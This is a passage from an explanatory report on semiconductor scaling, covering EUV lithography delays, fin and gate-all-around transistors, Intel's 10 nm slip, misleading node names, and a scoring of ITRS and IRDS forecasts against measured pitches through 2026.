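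With repeated passes, the old light could print nearly the whole range of the 10–20 nm target, but this had drawbacks. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, 2013 Edition, Executive Summary* (2013) listed higher costs, rough line edges, restricted layouts and strong magnification of small mask errors. Each pass also takes time and can introduce defects. If a chip has ten difficult layers and each pass succeeds 99% of the time, one pass per layer leaves 90% of chips intact (0.99^10), while four passes per layer leave 67% (0.99^40).

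Flash memory, which had the finest lines, was the first to move away from shrinking them. By 2015 manufacturers were selling flash chips with a half-pitch of 16 nm. According to the ITRS, going far below this would be difficult because each cell stored so few electrons and the voltage between neighbouring lines might break down the insulation at about 10 nm. The cost of repeated patterning was another drawback.

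Manufacturers started stacking memory cells in layers instead. The first stacked product, in 2013, had larger cells than flat flash memory but compensated with many layers. SemiWiki reported that by 2016 Samsung had announced a chip with 48 layers. Flash memory entered the 10–20 nm range and then moved back to larger features while its capacity kept growing.

### EUV as a forecast that missed

EUV lithography was meant to replace several passes with one. With a wavelength of 13.5 nm, an NA of 0.33 and a k₁ of 0.32, the formula gives a resolution of 13 nm, the figure that the Dutch manufacturer ASML quotes in *EUV lithography systems*.

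Researchers had worked on EUV since the mid-1980s. *EUV Lithography*, an Intel paper by Bjorkholm, reported that many people expected the industry to need a successor to optical lithography in about 2005. In 1997 Intel, Advanced Micro Devices and Motorola led a consortium that committed $250 million over three years. It hoped to have EUV in factories in the early 2000s, according to Intel's *Government-Industry Partnership To Develop Advanced Lithography Technology* (1997).

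Intel (2001) expected EUV production machines by 2005 and thought EUV would be the dominant method before 2010. According to Microprocessor Report, Intel's 2003 schedule called for EUV in 2009, with some use possibly starting in the 2007 generation. Intel (2004) kept the 2009 date. In 2004, as in 1997, EUV was expected in about five years.

ASML's dates slipped in the same way. Jos Benschop, who started its EUV programme in 1997, had predicted volume production in 2006. *ASML redefines EUV productivity roadmap* (2011) reported that the company promised commercially productive machines by mid-2012. In 2012 an executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, said EUV would be necessary after the 20 nm generation and that its problems would be solved within two years. New Electronics' *ASML claims EUV sales technology progress* later noted that this had apparently not happened.

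#### Light, masks and resists

Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including air and glass. The machine therefore has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The mask is also a mirror, made of many thin layers of silicon and molybdenum with the pattern on top. A good EUV mirror reflects about 70% of the light, so less than 3% remains after ten reflections (0.7^10 = 0.028).

To compensate for such losses, the source has to be very bright. ASML's supplier Cymer chose to drop 50,000 tiny beads of molten tin per second through a vacuum and hit each one with a laser, turning it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. ASML aimed for 250 watts, which corresponds to 125 wafers an hour according to *Making EUV* (Hofman 2022).

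ASML had once expected to reach 250 watts in 2013. That year Cymer reported only 55 watts, according to IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography's Prospects Are Brightening*. In April 2014, Nanowerk (2014) put total spending on EUV at $15 to $20 billion and the usual power of machines in the field at 10 to 15 watts. If throughput is proportional to power, that is enough for only five to eight wafers an hour.

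Much of the improvement came from hitting each droplet twice. A weak first pulse flattens the tin into a disc, so the main pulse strikes more of it. ASML reached 200 watts by early 2016 and announced 250 watts in July 2017, a tenfold improvement over 2012, as the ERC Association's *EUV ERC Industry Partner Achieves Milestone in EUV Lithography* reported.

The source was the main cause of the delay, in the judgement of Bits&Chips' *ASML's road to 1000 watt EUV source power*, but it was not the only problem. Chipmakers also needed:

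- masks without defects, and thin covers to keep dust off them
- resists that reacted to little light and still gave clean lines
- machines that rarely stopped, since test machines in 2016 were available 70 to 80% of the time, compared with a goal of 95% for 193 nm scanners

A brighter light source encouraged other companies to work on these problems. ASML blamed earlier delays partly on too little investment in light sources. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to help fund ASML's research, and the following year ASML bought Cymer.

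EUV entered volume production in 2019, when Samsung sold the first phones containing chips made with it. Benschop admitted that this was 13 years later than he had predicted. Only the late forecasts were close. In 2016, ASML expected production in about 2018, and TSMC expected to adopt EUV for its 5 nm generation in about 2020.

#### How much the delay mattered

Chris Mack, a lithography expert who had bet his sports car against EUV, pointed out in 2016 that the slowdown in shrinking could give EUV time to succeed. Only a few chip generations remained before transistors and wires reached their physical limits. If a new generation had kept arriving every two years, chipmakers might have finished shrinking them before EUV was ready.

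Without EUV, fine lines needed many passes, which slowed new generations, and the slower pace gave EUV time to mature. Features still shrank in the meantime. TSMC began volume production of its "7 nm" generation in 2018 using only 193 nm light.

### The fin-shaped transistor

When the channel is very short, the gate no longer has sole control of the energy barrier between source and drain. The voltage on the nearby drain also lowers the barrier, so current leaks through. The leakage is worst in the silicon deeper below the gate, where the gate's influence is weakest.

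For decades engineers had strengthened the gate's control by thinning the insulator and adding impurities to the channel. By 2010 they could not take either method much further. Thinner insulators leaked current by tunnelling, even with the new high-k materials, and more impurities slowed the current and increased the variation between transistors.

In a fin transistor, or FinFET, the channel is a thin wall of silicon that stands up from the chip, and the gate wraps around both sides and the top. This keeps every part of the channel close to the gate. The channel also needs few impurities, which reduces the random differences between transistors that Seitz had worried about in 1997.

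Better control allows a lower voltage. Suppose a flat transistor needs 100 mV less on the gate for each tenfold reduction in current. To cut leakage a thousandfold, its threshold voltage has to be about 300 mV. A fin transistor that needs 70 mV per tenfold reduction achieves the same with 210 mV. The designer can lower the supply voltage by the 90 mV difference without losing speed, or keep the supply voltage the same and get a faster transistor. The physical minimum at room temperature is about 60 mV per tenfold reduction, so fins allowed some further voltage reduction but did not bring back Dennard scaling.

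The fin also saves area because current flows along both its sides and its top. A fin 40 nm high and 8 nm thick acts like a flat channel 88 nm wide (40 + 40 + 8). Making fins taller increases the current without taking up more of the chip's surface.

Researchers published papers on fin transistors in the late 1990s. Intel introduced the design in its 22 nm generation in 2012, and TSMC followed at 16 nm and Samsung at 14 nm. Like EUV, it took well over a decade to get from the laboratory to the factory, but chipmakers had it ready when flat transistors could not be shrunk much further.

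ITRS forecast that the fin would last for two or three more generations, until about the end of 2020. After that, it would be too difficult to make the fins thin enough and leave space for electrical contacts. The next design was the gate-all-around transistor, in which the gate completely surrounds a thin wire or sheet of silicon. HPCwire, reporting on the same roadmap, dated the change to about 2019.

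### Intel's delays at 14 nm and 10 nm

Intel had introduced a new generation about every two years and was usually ahead of its competitors. Its schedule slipped slightly at 14 nm and badly at 10 nm.

| Generation | Early plan | Revised plans | Products in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | production by the end of 2013 | early 2014 | late 2014 to early 2015 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | second half of 2017, then 2019 | second half of 2019 |

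In October 2013 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the 14 nm process was producing too many defects and production would start a quarter late. In July 2015 he postponed the first 10 nm chip to the second half of 2017. MIT Technology Review gave the previous date as 2016, and IEEE Spectrum's *Intel Hits Snag On The Way To Next-Generation Chips* gave an early estimate of 2015. Krzanich said Intel now needed two and a half years per generation, partly because finer features were hard to print.

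Intel fell behind even that pace. It shipped a small number of 10 nm chips in 2018, but in April of that year Krzanich moved volume production to 2019 because too few of the chips worked. He explained that Intel had designed the process to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, where a normal step would have doubled the number. Without EUV, some layers needed five or six passes. His successor, Bob Swan, also said in 2019 that Intel's target had been too ambitious.

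The 10 nm generation was Intel's first with a half-pitch below 20 nm, at 18 nm. It arrived about three years after the planned date of 2016, and nearly five years passed between the first 14 nm products and 10 nm products in volume. TSMC's success with 193 nm light in 2018 supports Intel's explanation, because TSMC spaced its finest wires slightly further apart, at a half-pitch of 20 nm. Both companies were working near the limit of repeated patterning, where slightly tighter spacing could delay a process by years.

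### How node names parted from measurements

None of the important feature spacings on Intel's "10 nm" chips measured 10 nm. Node names stopped matching measured features in the mid-1990s, when gates began to shrink faster than the spacing of wires. By 2003, some companies were naming nodes by the average of half-pitch and printed gate length.

Later names no longer needed any measurement. Companies multiplied the previous name by 0.7 and rounded the result:

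- 32 × 0.7 = 22
- 22 × 0.7 = 15, which became "16" or "14"
- 14 × 0.7 = 10
- 10 × 0.7 = 7

The name of a new generation, such as "22 nm", implies that density has doubled. That may be roughly true if better layouts make up for wires that have not moved closer together, but the name no longer refers to a physical length. Logic half-pitch stayed at 40 nm from 2010 to 2013, while the leading generation went from "32 nm" to "22 nm".

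The ITRS stopped using nodes as its main measure in 2005, but the 2013 edition brought the names back to help readers match its tables with real products. Two years later, a presentation by the roadmap's More Moore group proposed names based on actual distances, because pitch no longer corresponded to the node. In this scheme, P70M52 meant a gate pitch of 70 nm and a metal pitch of 52 nm, but chipmakers kept their own names.

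Process names misled people outside the industry. Scientific American's *The Billion-Dollar Race to Reinvent the Computer Chip* described Intel's transistors as 14 nanometres wide, whereas SemiWiki put the gate length in phones with 14 or 16 nm technology at about 34 nm. Anyone going by the names would have said the 10–20 nm target was reached in 2014, but a metal pitch of 52 nm gives a half-pitch of 26 nm, which is still outside the range.

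### The last ITRS and the 2017 white paper

The 2015 edition of the ITRS was the last. SemiWiki counted 19 companies building leading-edge factories in 2001 and four in 2016. Semiconductor Digest pointed out that the remaining companies had little reason to compare plans with their closest competitors. Large customers such as Apple and Qualcomm were also starting to dictate what chips should do and did not want to discuss their needs in a shared forum, according to Vice's *Moore's Law Gets an Expiration Date*.

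This final edition became known for its forecast that gates would stop getting shorter in about 2020 or 2021. In the 2013 edition, they were still projected to shrink until 2028. Simulations at Purdue University helped change the forecast. They indicated that the current through a transistor would rise for a few more years and then fall, partly because of lower voltages. In channels shorter than 10 nm, electrons would also tunnel directly from source to drain, which makes a transistor harder to turn off.

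Cost was the other reason. Shorter gates were possible, but the roadmap's contributors did not think they would be worth the money. MIT Technology Review took the forecast to mean that Moore's law was "grinding to a halt". But the roadmap's half-pitch tables still showed rapid shrinking:

| Half-pitch forecast in the 2015 edition | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
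| DRAM | 24 nm | 22 nm | 18 nm | 15 nm | 12 nm | 9 nm | 8 nm |
| Logic, metal | 26 nm | 18 nm | 12 nm | 10 nm | 6 nm | 6 nm | 6 nm |

The contributors expected logic chips to enter the 10–20 nm range in 2017 and reach 10 nm in 2021, four years earlier than on a three-year cycle starting from 40 nm in 2013. They expected logic half-pitch to also stop shrinking after 2024, and manufacturers to then stack transistors in layers, as flash memory makers were already doing.

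In March 2017 engineers working on the successor roadmap, the IRDS, published a white paper that put the end of conventional scaling at about 2024. As Merritt (2017) explained in *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, chips had become cheaper because gate pitch, metal pitch and the height of standard circuit blocks all shrank together. The engineers expected that by 2024 there would be no room left for the contacts between gates. Channel length would settle at about 12 nm and gate pitch at 24 nm, with about 11 nm reserved for the contact.

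These numbers look too optimistic. Gate pitch also has to include two insulating spacers, and 24 − 12 − 11 leaves 1 nm for both. In 2020 the IRDS raised the final gate pitch to about 38 nm. So the white paper was probably right that space for contacts would end the shrinking of gate pitch, but the final size it predicted was too small.

### Did transistors stop getting cheaper?

For computing power, the price of a transistor matters more than its size. Michael Mayberry, who ran components research at Intel, told Scientific American that "cost per function is the game". If nearly all chips work, the calculation is

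cost per transistor = cost per area of finished silicon × area per transistor

The 2015 ITRS aimed to halve transistor area with each generation while the cost of a wafer rose by less than 25%. At that limit, a transistor would cost 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 times as much as before, a fall of about 37%. This is 21% a year if a generation takes two years and 14% if it takes three. Even in the industry's own plan, then, transistors were getting cheaper at well below the historical rate of 29% a year.

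Some analysts thought the cost per transistor had stopped falling. The Linley Group, a consultancy, estimated that a dollar bought 20 million transistors in both the 28 nm generation of 2012 and the 20 nm generation of 2014, and 19 million in the 16 nm generation of 2015. In 2002, a dollar had bought 2.6 million.

Intel disagreed, and in 2014 Mark Bohr, one of its senior process engineers, presented figures in which the cost per area was rising faster than before but the area per transistor was falling faster still. A standard memory cell, for example, shrank from 0.108 µm² at 22 nm to 0.059 µm² at 14 nm. The cost per area would have to rise by about 83% to cancel that gain (0.108 ÷ 0.059 = 1.83).

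Both sides may have been right about the factories they described. TSMC kept the wiring of its 20 nm generation when it introduced fin transistors at 16 nm, so density improved little while the process became more expensive. Intel shrank the wires and improved the fins in the same step. But Intel published its cost curve without the underlying dollar amounts, and its estimate for 10 nm depended on the process working on time. The Linley figures cover only two generations after 2012, too few to establish that transistors had permanently stopped getting cheaper.

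### The rising research effort

Sustaining Moore's law also took ever more research. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of chipmakers and equipment suppliers by the wages of highly skilled workers. They compared this with the growth in transistors per chip, which they took to be a steady 35% a year.

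Between 1971 and 2014 the research effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971. That is a fall of about 7% a year, which meant the industry had to double its research effort roughly every ten years to keep the same pace.

The exact factor is uncertain because companies also spend research money on things other than density, and Bloom and his co-authors had to estimate how much to count. They also assumed steady growth, which leaves out any slowdown near the end of the period that would make the fall in productivity larger. The result fits Gordon Moore's 1995 warning that money would limit progress. It also helps explain why so many companies gave up leading-edge manufacturing, since only a firm with very large sales could spread such research costs over enough chips.

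## When 10–20 nm circuits arrived, and how the forecasts scored

Logic chips reached a half-pitch of 20 nm in 2018, and DRAM was at about 18 nm that year. This was about three years earlier than the pace of the 1994 roadmap implied (about 2021), but about five years later than the two-year cycle of the years around 2000 implied (about 2013). Gate length reached 20 nm about nine years late, and clock speeds never came near the roadmaps' figures. Half-pitch has also shrunk more slowly since 2020, and the smallest in production in late 2026 was about 11 nm.

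### Dimensions of each generation

Lengths are in nanometres. The last column gives the gate length that the 2020 IRDS listed for the year of production or, if that year isn't listed, for the latest listed year before it.

| Generation | Volume production | Minimum metal pitch | Half-pitch | Contacted gate pitch | Gate length (roadmap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC "7 nm" | 2018 | 40 | 20 | 54 (roadmap) | 20 |
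| Intel 10 nm | 2019 | 36 | 18 | 54 | 20 |
| TSMC "5 nm" | 2020 | 28 | 14 | 51 | 18 |
| TSMC "3 nm", first version | end of 2022 | not published | – | 45 | 16 |
| TSMC "3 nm", second version | 2023 | 23 | 11.5 | 48 | 16 |
| Intel 4 | 2023 | 30 | 15 | 50 | 16 |
| Intel 3 | 2024 | 30 | 15 | 50 | 16 |
| TSMC "2 nm" | late 2025 | about 22 | about 11 | about 48 | 14 |
| Intel 18A | 2025 | 32 | 16 | 50 | 14 |

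Most of Intel's wire pitches come from Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025), which lists the pitch of the lowest layer. That layer isn't always the tightest. In the 10 nm generation its pitch was 40 nm, while the tightest pitch on the chip was 36 nm.

TSMC publishes less. It presented two papers on its "3 nm" generation in December 2022, and Jones (2023) complained in *IEDM 2022* that one gave only the gate pitch and the other only the metal pitch. For the "5 nm" generation, *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* (James) gives a gate pitch of 51 nm, compared with 45 nm for "3 nm", and a teardown found a minimum pitch of 28 nm.

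Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, found no pitches in TSMC's paper on "2 nm", so the table uses figures for that class of technology in general. The metal pitch is from Semiconductor Engineering's *Key Technologies To Extend EUV To 14 Angstroms*, and the gate pitch is from imec, a Belgian research institute that develops future manufacturing technology with chipmakers.

The gate lengths are the least reliable column, because chipmakers seldom publish them. They come from *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Lithography* (2020), a chapter of the roadmap that the engineers' association IEEE took over in 2016. SemiWiki estimated 34 nm for phone chips of about 2015, which is hard to reconcile with 20 nm in 2018, so the date for a 20 nm gate could be wrong by a few years.

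Two of the newer generations have wider spacing than the ones they replaced. TSMC's first "3 nm" process had the tightest gate pitch of any contract chipmaker, but WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) estimated that it needed 25 layers printed with EUV light, almost 80% more than "5 nm" needed. For the second version, which most customers use, TSMC widened the gate pitch from 45 to 48 nm and replaced double exposures with single ones on three critical layers. These changes cut the estimate to 19 EUV layers.

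Intel widened its lowest wires from 30 to 32 nm when it introduced 18A, and can print them in a single pass. The chips still became about 30% denser. Designers build logic from standard cells, ready-made blocks that all have the same height, and a fair measure of density is

cell area = gate pitch × cell height

Intel's densest cells shrank from 50 × 210 = 10,500 nm² to 50 × 160 = 8,000 nm². The gate pitch did not change, so the whole gain came from reducing the cell height. Intel achieved part of this by moving the power wires to the back of the chip, which Tom's Hardware credits with 8 to 10% more density.

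### The "18 nm generation" of 2020

IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Executive Summary* (2020) put the minimum metal pitch of that year's new logic chips at 36 nm, or a half-pitch of 18 nm, and objected to manufacturers calling this node "5 nm".

The editors were right about the names, but their number was one generation out of date. Intel's 10 nm chips, which had been in volume production since 2019, had a pitch of 36 nm. Phones with TSMC's "5 nm" chips were on sale by Christmas 2020, and those chips had a pitch of 28 nm, or a half-pitch of 14 nm. The lithography chapter of the same roadmap edition is closer to the measurements, listing 18 nm for 2018 and 15 nm for 2020.

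The mistake made the remaining room for shrinking look larger than it was. *Semiconductor industry now "barely in the 18 nm generation" according to IEEE* (Frazzoli, 2020) reports that the roadmap projected half-pitch would stop shrinking at 7 or 8 nm by about 2030, and that its editors argued Moore's law had another ten years because the real dimensions were still so large. If each step reduces half-pitch to 0.7 times its previous size, reaching 8 nm takes 2.3 steps from 18 nm but only 1.6 from 14 nm.

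### Memory chips

IEEE's lithography chapter lists DRAM half-pitches of 18 nm for 2018, 17.5 nm for 2020 and 17 nm for 2022, and forecasts 14 nm for 2025. These are roadmap values, not measurements. The same table's logic values for 2018 and 2020 are within 2 nm of the measured pitches, so its DRAM values for those years are probably about as accurate. The table starts in 2018, so DRAM may have fallen below 20 nm a little earlier.

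DRAM has shrunk slowly since then. Going from 18 to 14 nm in seven years would raise density by a factor of 1.65, equivalent to doubling about every ten years. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a review of an earlier forecast of computing growth, independently estimates recent DRAM scaling at roughly a doubling per decade.

Flash memory had reached 16 nm by 2015. Manufacturers then went back to larger cells and stacked them in layers. By 2020 they were mass-producing chips with 96 layers, according to IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Update More Moore* (2020).

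The arrival dates by measure are as follows:

| Measure | First at 20 nm or below | At 10 nm or below by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Flash half-pitch | by 2015 | no, manufacturers stacked cells instead |
| DRAM half-pitch | by 2018 | no |
| Logic metal half-pitch | 2018 (one company), 2019 (two) | no, about 11 nm |
| Gate length | about 2018 | no |
| Half the gate pitch | not yet (22.5 nm at the tightest) | no |

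By half the gate pitch, the target is still ahead. On imec's current plans it arrives in 2038.

### Scoring the forecasts

The table scores forecasts from the roadmaps and extrapolations of their pace. A forecast still unmet in December 2026 counts as late by at least the time since its target date.

| Forecast | Forecast date | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nm half-pitch, at the pace of the 1994 roadmap | about 2021 | 2018 | 3 years early |
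| 20 nm half-pitch, at the pace of the 1997 roadmap | about 2020 | 2018 | 2 years early |
| 20 nm half-pitch, two-year cycle continued from 2002 | about 2013 | 2018 | 5 years late |
| 18 nm DRAM half-pitch (2003 edition) | 2018 | by 2018 | on time |
| 21 nm processor half-pitch (2003 edition) | 2018 | 20 nm in 2018 | on time |
| 14 nm logic half-pitch (2009 edition) | 2020 | 2020 | on time |
| 12 nm logic half-pitch (2015 edition) | 2019 | 2023 | 4 years late |
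| 10 nm logic half-pitch (2015 edition) | 2021 | not reached | at least 5 years late |
| 20 nm gate length (2003 edition) | 2009 | about 2018 | about 9 years late |
| 10 nm gate length (2003 edition) | 2015 | not reached | at least 11 years late |
| 10 GHz clock (1997 edition) | 2012 | not reached | at least 14 years late |
| 12.4 GHz clock (2007 edition) | 2020 | 3.1 GHz in 2020 | at least 6 years late |

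The extrapolation from 1994 was closer than the two-year cycle, but it erred in the opposite direction. The official dates in the 2003 roadmap were the closest. They were based on the industry's four-year lead over the 1994 schedule and an assumed return to three years per generation. DRAM went from 90 nm in 2004 to 18 nm in 2018, which is 4.6 steps in 14 years, or almost exactly three years each. The roadmap committee had predicted this slowdown in every edition since 1999 and was right about its pace, though not about when it would start.

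The industry was about four years ahead of the 1994 schedule in 2004 and still about three years ahead in 2018, so it lost only about a year of its lead during the years of difficult printing.

Logic half-pitch shrank less steadily. It stayed at 40 nm from 2010 to 2013, then fell to 14 nm by 2020, averaging 2.3 years per step. The 2009 edition's forecast for 2020 was right, even though it missed the stall. This was partly luck and perhaps partly planning, because companies used the roadmap's dates as targets.

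Forecasters did worse once they were close to the event. In 2015 the roadmap's contributors expected logic to reach 12 nm in four years, and it took eight. A 2017 white paper that Merritt reported on forecast a gate pitch of 24 nm by 2024, half of what TSMC uses now. The forecasters had seen logic catching up after 2013 and seem to have assumed that it would continue at that speed.

#### Gate length and clock speed

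The 2003 edition forecast that a 20 nm gate would arrive nine years before a 20 nm DRAM half-pitch, but the two arrived at about the same time. It also forecast a 7 nm gate for 2018, a little over a third of the length that the 2020 roadmap lists for that year.

The forecasters had assumed that chipmakers would keep shortening the gate to make transistors faster. But a shorter gate leaks more, and after clock speeds levelled off, a chip could make little use of the extra speed. Placing wires closer together (a smaller half-pitch) still fit more transistors into the same area, which customers paid for. Factories could always do this at extra cost by printing a layer in more passes, but they had no comparable fix for leakage.

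The forecasts of clock speed had the largest errors. The 2005 edition forecast 73 GHz for 2020, about 24 times the 3.1 GHz that IEEE gave for processors at their normal voltage that year. Processors can briefly run faster, but power limits them to 4 to 6 GHz, according to IEEE's executive summary, so the forecast was still at least 12 times too high.

The 2020 roadmap projected that clock speeds would fall after 2025, to 2.9 GHz by 2034. If power per square millimetre is capped at its 2020 level, the average clock speed falls to 0.8 GHz.

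### On-chip memory stops shrinking

A processor keeps the data it uses most often in SRAM (static random-access memory), which is built from the same kind of transistors as the logic and usually uses six per bit. SRAM cells shrank reliably with each generation until about 2020.

| TSMC generation | SRAM cell area | SRAM density |
|---|---|---|
| "7 nm" | 0.027 µm² | 25 Mb/mm² |
| "5 nm" | 0.021 µm² | 32 Mb/mm² |
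| "3 nm", first version | 0.0199 µm² | – |
| "3 nm", second version | 0.021 µm² | – |
| "2 nm" | 0.021 µm² | 38 Mb/mm² |

If the SRAM cell had kept halving every three years after 2018, it would have measured about 0.005 µm² in 2025. TSMC first announced a 20% gain in SRAM density for "3 nm", but at the conference in December 2022 the gain turned out to be 5% for the first version and zero for the second. WikiChip Fuse called this a catastrophe for chip designers.

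Sources disagree about the area of a "2 nm" SRAM cell. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gives 0.0175 µm², which would mean that shrinking had resumed. Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, gives 0.021 µm², from TSMC's presentation in early 2025.

The published densities help to explain the difference. A block of SRAM also contains circuits for reading and writing, so the cells fill only part of it:

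share of area filled by cells = density × cell area

- "7 nm": 25 × 0.027 = 68%
- "5 nm": 32 × 0.021 = 67%
- "2 nm" with a 0.021 µm² cell: 38.1 × 0.021 = 80%
- "2 nm" with a 0.0175 µm² cell: 38.1 × 0.0175 = 67%

The smaller cell size is exactly what you get from the new density if you assume that the cells' share of the area stayed at two thirds. TSMC's account is more convincing because it describes how engineers shrank the surrounding circuits and put more cells in each block. They can't repeat that for long, since the surrounding circuits now take up only a fifth of the area.

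Intel's cell shrank from 0.024 µm² in Intel 4 to 0.021 µm² in 18A, only matching the size of TSMC's 2020 cell.

SRAM scaling stalled before logic scaling because the SRAM layout could not be packed any tighter. Designers made logic cells shorter by using fewer fins per transistor and packing the parts of a cell more tightly. The densest SRAM cell already uses one fin per transistor, so it can shrink only if the fins and gates move closer together. IEEE's roadmap attributes the stall to slower reductions in fin and gate pitch.

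The stall limits what a whole chip gains. TSMC describes a typical chip as 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits, which also barely shrink. WikiChip Fuse calculated that the second "3 nm" version packs logic 1.56 times as densely as "5 nm". The new area of the same chip is then

0.5 ÷ 1.56 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.82

The whole chip becomes only 22% denser. Designers can respond by putting SRAM and analog circuits on separate chips made with an older, cheaper process and joining the chips in one package.

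### Why gates and wires can't move much closer

In the 2020 roadmap, gate pitch stops shrinking at 38 nm because the gate, the contact and the two spacers each have a practical minimum width.

#### Leakage at short gates

Fins reduced the leakage of short transistors, but a shorter channel needs a thinner fin. Lammers reported a December 2024 talk at the industry's main device conference in which Victor Moroz of the software company Synopsys explained why fins can't get much thinner. The width of etched fins varies with a standard deviation of about 0.6 nm, and a fin thinner than about 3.5 nm is likely to collapse, so the intended width has to be at least 5.5 nm.

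Gate-all-around transistors use a stack of flat silicon sheets instead of a fin. The factory grows the sheets layer by layer rather than etching them to width, so their thickness varies by less than 0.2 nm. Designers can also choose wide sheets for more current or narrow ones to save power. Samsung adopted the design for its "3 nm" generation, TSMC for "2 nm", and Intel for 18A. TechInsights' *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization* (2026), which analyzes an Intel laptop processor, describes four sheets per transistor.

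The 2020 roadmap projected that gates would stop shrinking at about 12 nm even with this design. That may be too pessimistic, since Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* reports that Intel researchers have built gate-all-around transistors with 6 nm gates that perform well. The researchers kept the sheets 3 nm thick because electrons move less easily through thinner ones.

The result does little by itself to increase density. Semiconductor Digest reports that the gates in these test devices were 45 nm apart, a pitch TSMC had already reached in 2022 with longer gates. A shorter gate leaves more room for the contact, but the pitch shrinks only if chipmakers do not need that room.

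#### Contact area

Current enters and leaves a transistor through metal contacts, whose resistance rises as their area shrinks. Narrowing a contact from 20 to 14 nm raises its resistance by about 40% if nothing else changes. IEEE's roadmap estimates that the resistance around the channel already reduces a transistor's current by 40% or more, and projects that the narrowest acceptable contact will be about 14 nm wide.

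The spacers keep the contact from touching the gate. Thinner spacers bring the two pieces of metal closer together, so the metal stores more charge and switching slows. Thinner spacers are also more likely to fail. TSMC used a better insulating material and put a protective cap on top of the gate, so that a contact printed 3 nm out of place does not cause a short circuit. The cap also lets the contact use all the space between the spacers, which TSMC says lowered the contact's resistance by 45%.

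#### Wire resistance

Copper wires need a lining to keep the copper from spreading into the insulator, and the lining can't shrink in proportion to the wire. If the lining takes up 2 nm on each side, the copper is 16 nm wide in a 20 nm wire but only 6 nm wide in a 10 nm wire, so halving the wire's width reduces the copper to 38% of its former width. Electrons in a narrow wire also collide more often with its surfaces and with the boundaries between its crystals. For these reasons, IEEE's roadmap describes wire resistance as rising exponentially. The insulation between wires can also break down if they are too close together.

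In TSMC's "3 nm" chips, power passes down through 15 layers of metal, and the vertical connections have a total resistance of about 550 ohms. Jones expects that supplying power from the back of the chip will cut this resistance more than tenfold. Intel's 18A was the first mass-produced process to supply power this way, and TSMC planned to follow with its A16 process in the second half of 2026.

These limits reduce the benefit of each new generation. The 2020 roadmap projected that circuits with realistic wiring would get 6% faster per generation until 2025, and slightly slower on average over the whole period to 2034. It projected that the energy for each switching event would fall by about 11% per generation, compared with two thirds under Dennard scaling.

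#### Random defects in printing

Lithography is less of an obstacle than it was, because EUV machines can print every line in the roadmap down to 10 nm with two exposures. The remaining difficulty is randomness. EUV light delivers a limited number of photons, and a smaller feature receives fewer of them, so random gaps in exposure are more likely to break a line or close a hole.

IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2022 Edition Lithography* (2022) calculates how much more light per area smaller features need. If a feature's sides shrink by 20%, its area falls to 0.8² = 0.64 of the original. The machine then has to deliver about 1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56 times as much light per area to trigger the same number of reactions in the feature. At a given source power, each wafer therefore takes longer to expose.

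### Where shrinking stands in late 2026

The three companies still making leading-edge chips have all reached the "2 nm" class. TSMC started mass production in the fourth quarter of 2025, and TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reported that five of its factories would begin increasing output in 2026. In July 2026, TechInsights' *Intel 18A vs Samsung SF2 vs TSMC N2* (2026) reported that TSMC's process was in high-volume production and Intel's 18A had entered manufacturing. At Samsung, 50 to 60% of the 2 nm chips worked.

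TSMC's "2 nm" is about 15% denser than "3 nm" for a typical chip, and its A16 process was to add another 7 to 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. With 15% more transistors per wafer, each transistor gets cheaper only if the wafer costs less than 15% more. Press reports put the price of a "2 nm" wafer at $30,000, compared with less than $20,000 for "3 nm", which would make each transistor at least 30% more expensive. Jones doubts the $30,000 figure and estimates that customers who buy in volume pay less.

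Half-pitch fell from 20 to 14 nm between 2018 and 2020, a full step (a factor of 0.7) in two years. From 2020 to 2025 it fell only from 14 to about 11 nm. At that rate a full step takes about seven years.

#### The date for 8 nm

The roadmaps were slow to reflect this change. The 2020 and 2022 editions both expected a half-pitch of 12 nm in 2022, 10 nm in 2025 and 8 nm in 2028. TSMC passed 12 nm about a year late and missed 10 nm in 2025. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update Lithography & Patterning* (2023) kept the old dates. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* compares these roadmaps with a newer one that puts 8 nm in 2033, a delay of five years.

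The roadmap attributes the delay partly to tighter cell layouts, power supplied from the back and several chips in one package, which raise density or performance without closer wires and so reduce the need for them. The review leaves open whether shrinking has hit a limit or companies are taking the easier gains first. TSMC greatly increased the number of EUV layers in its first "3 nm" process and then reduced it in the second, which suggests that both are true, and that closer spacing was possible but cost more than it was worth to most customers.

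#### imec's plan to 2038

imec's roadmap of May 2026 covers the generations after "2 nm", which it names in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre). Tom's Hardware gives the gate pitches and cell heights, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Cell area (pitch × height) | Density relative to "2 nm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2 nm" | in production | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,336 nm² | 1.0 |
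| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,175 nm² | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,116 nm² | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 3,360 nm² | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,688 nm² | 2.4 |
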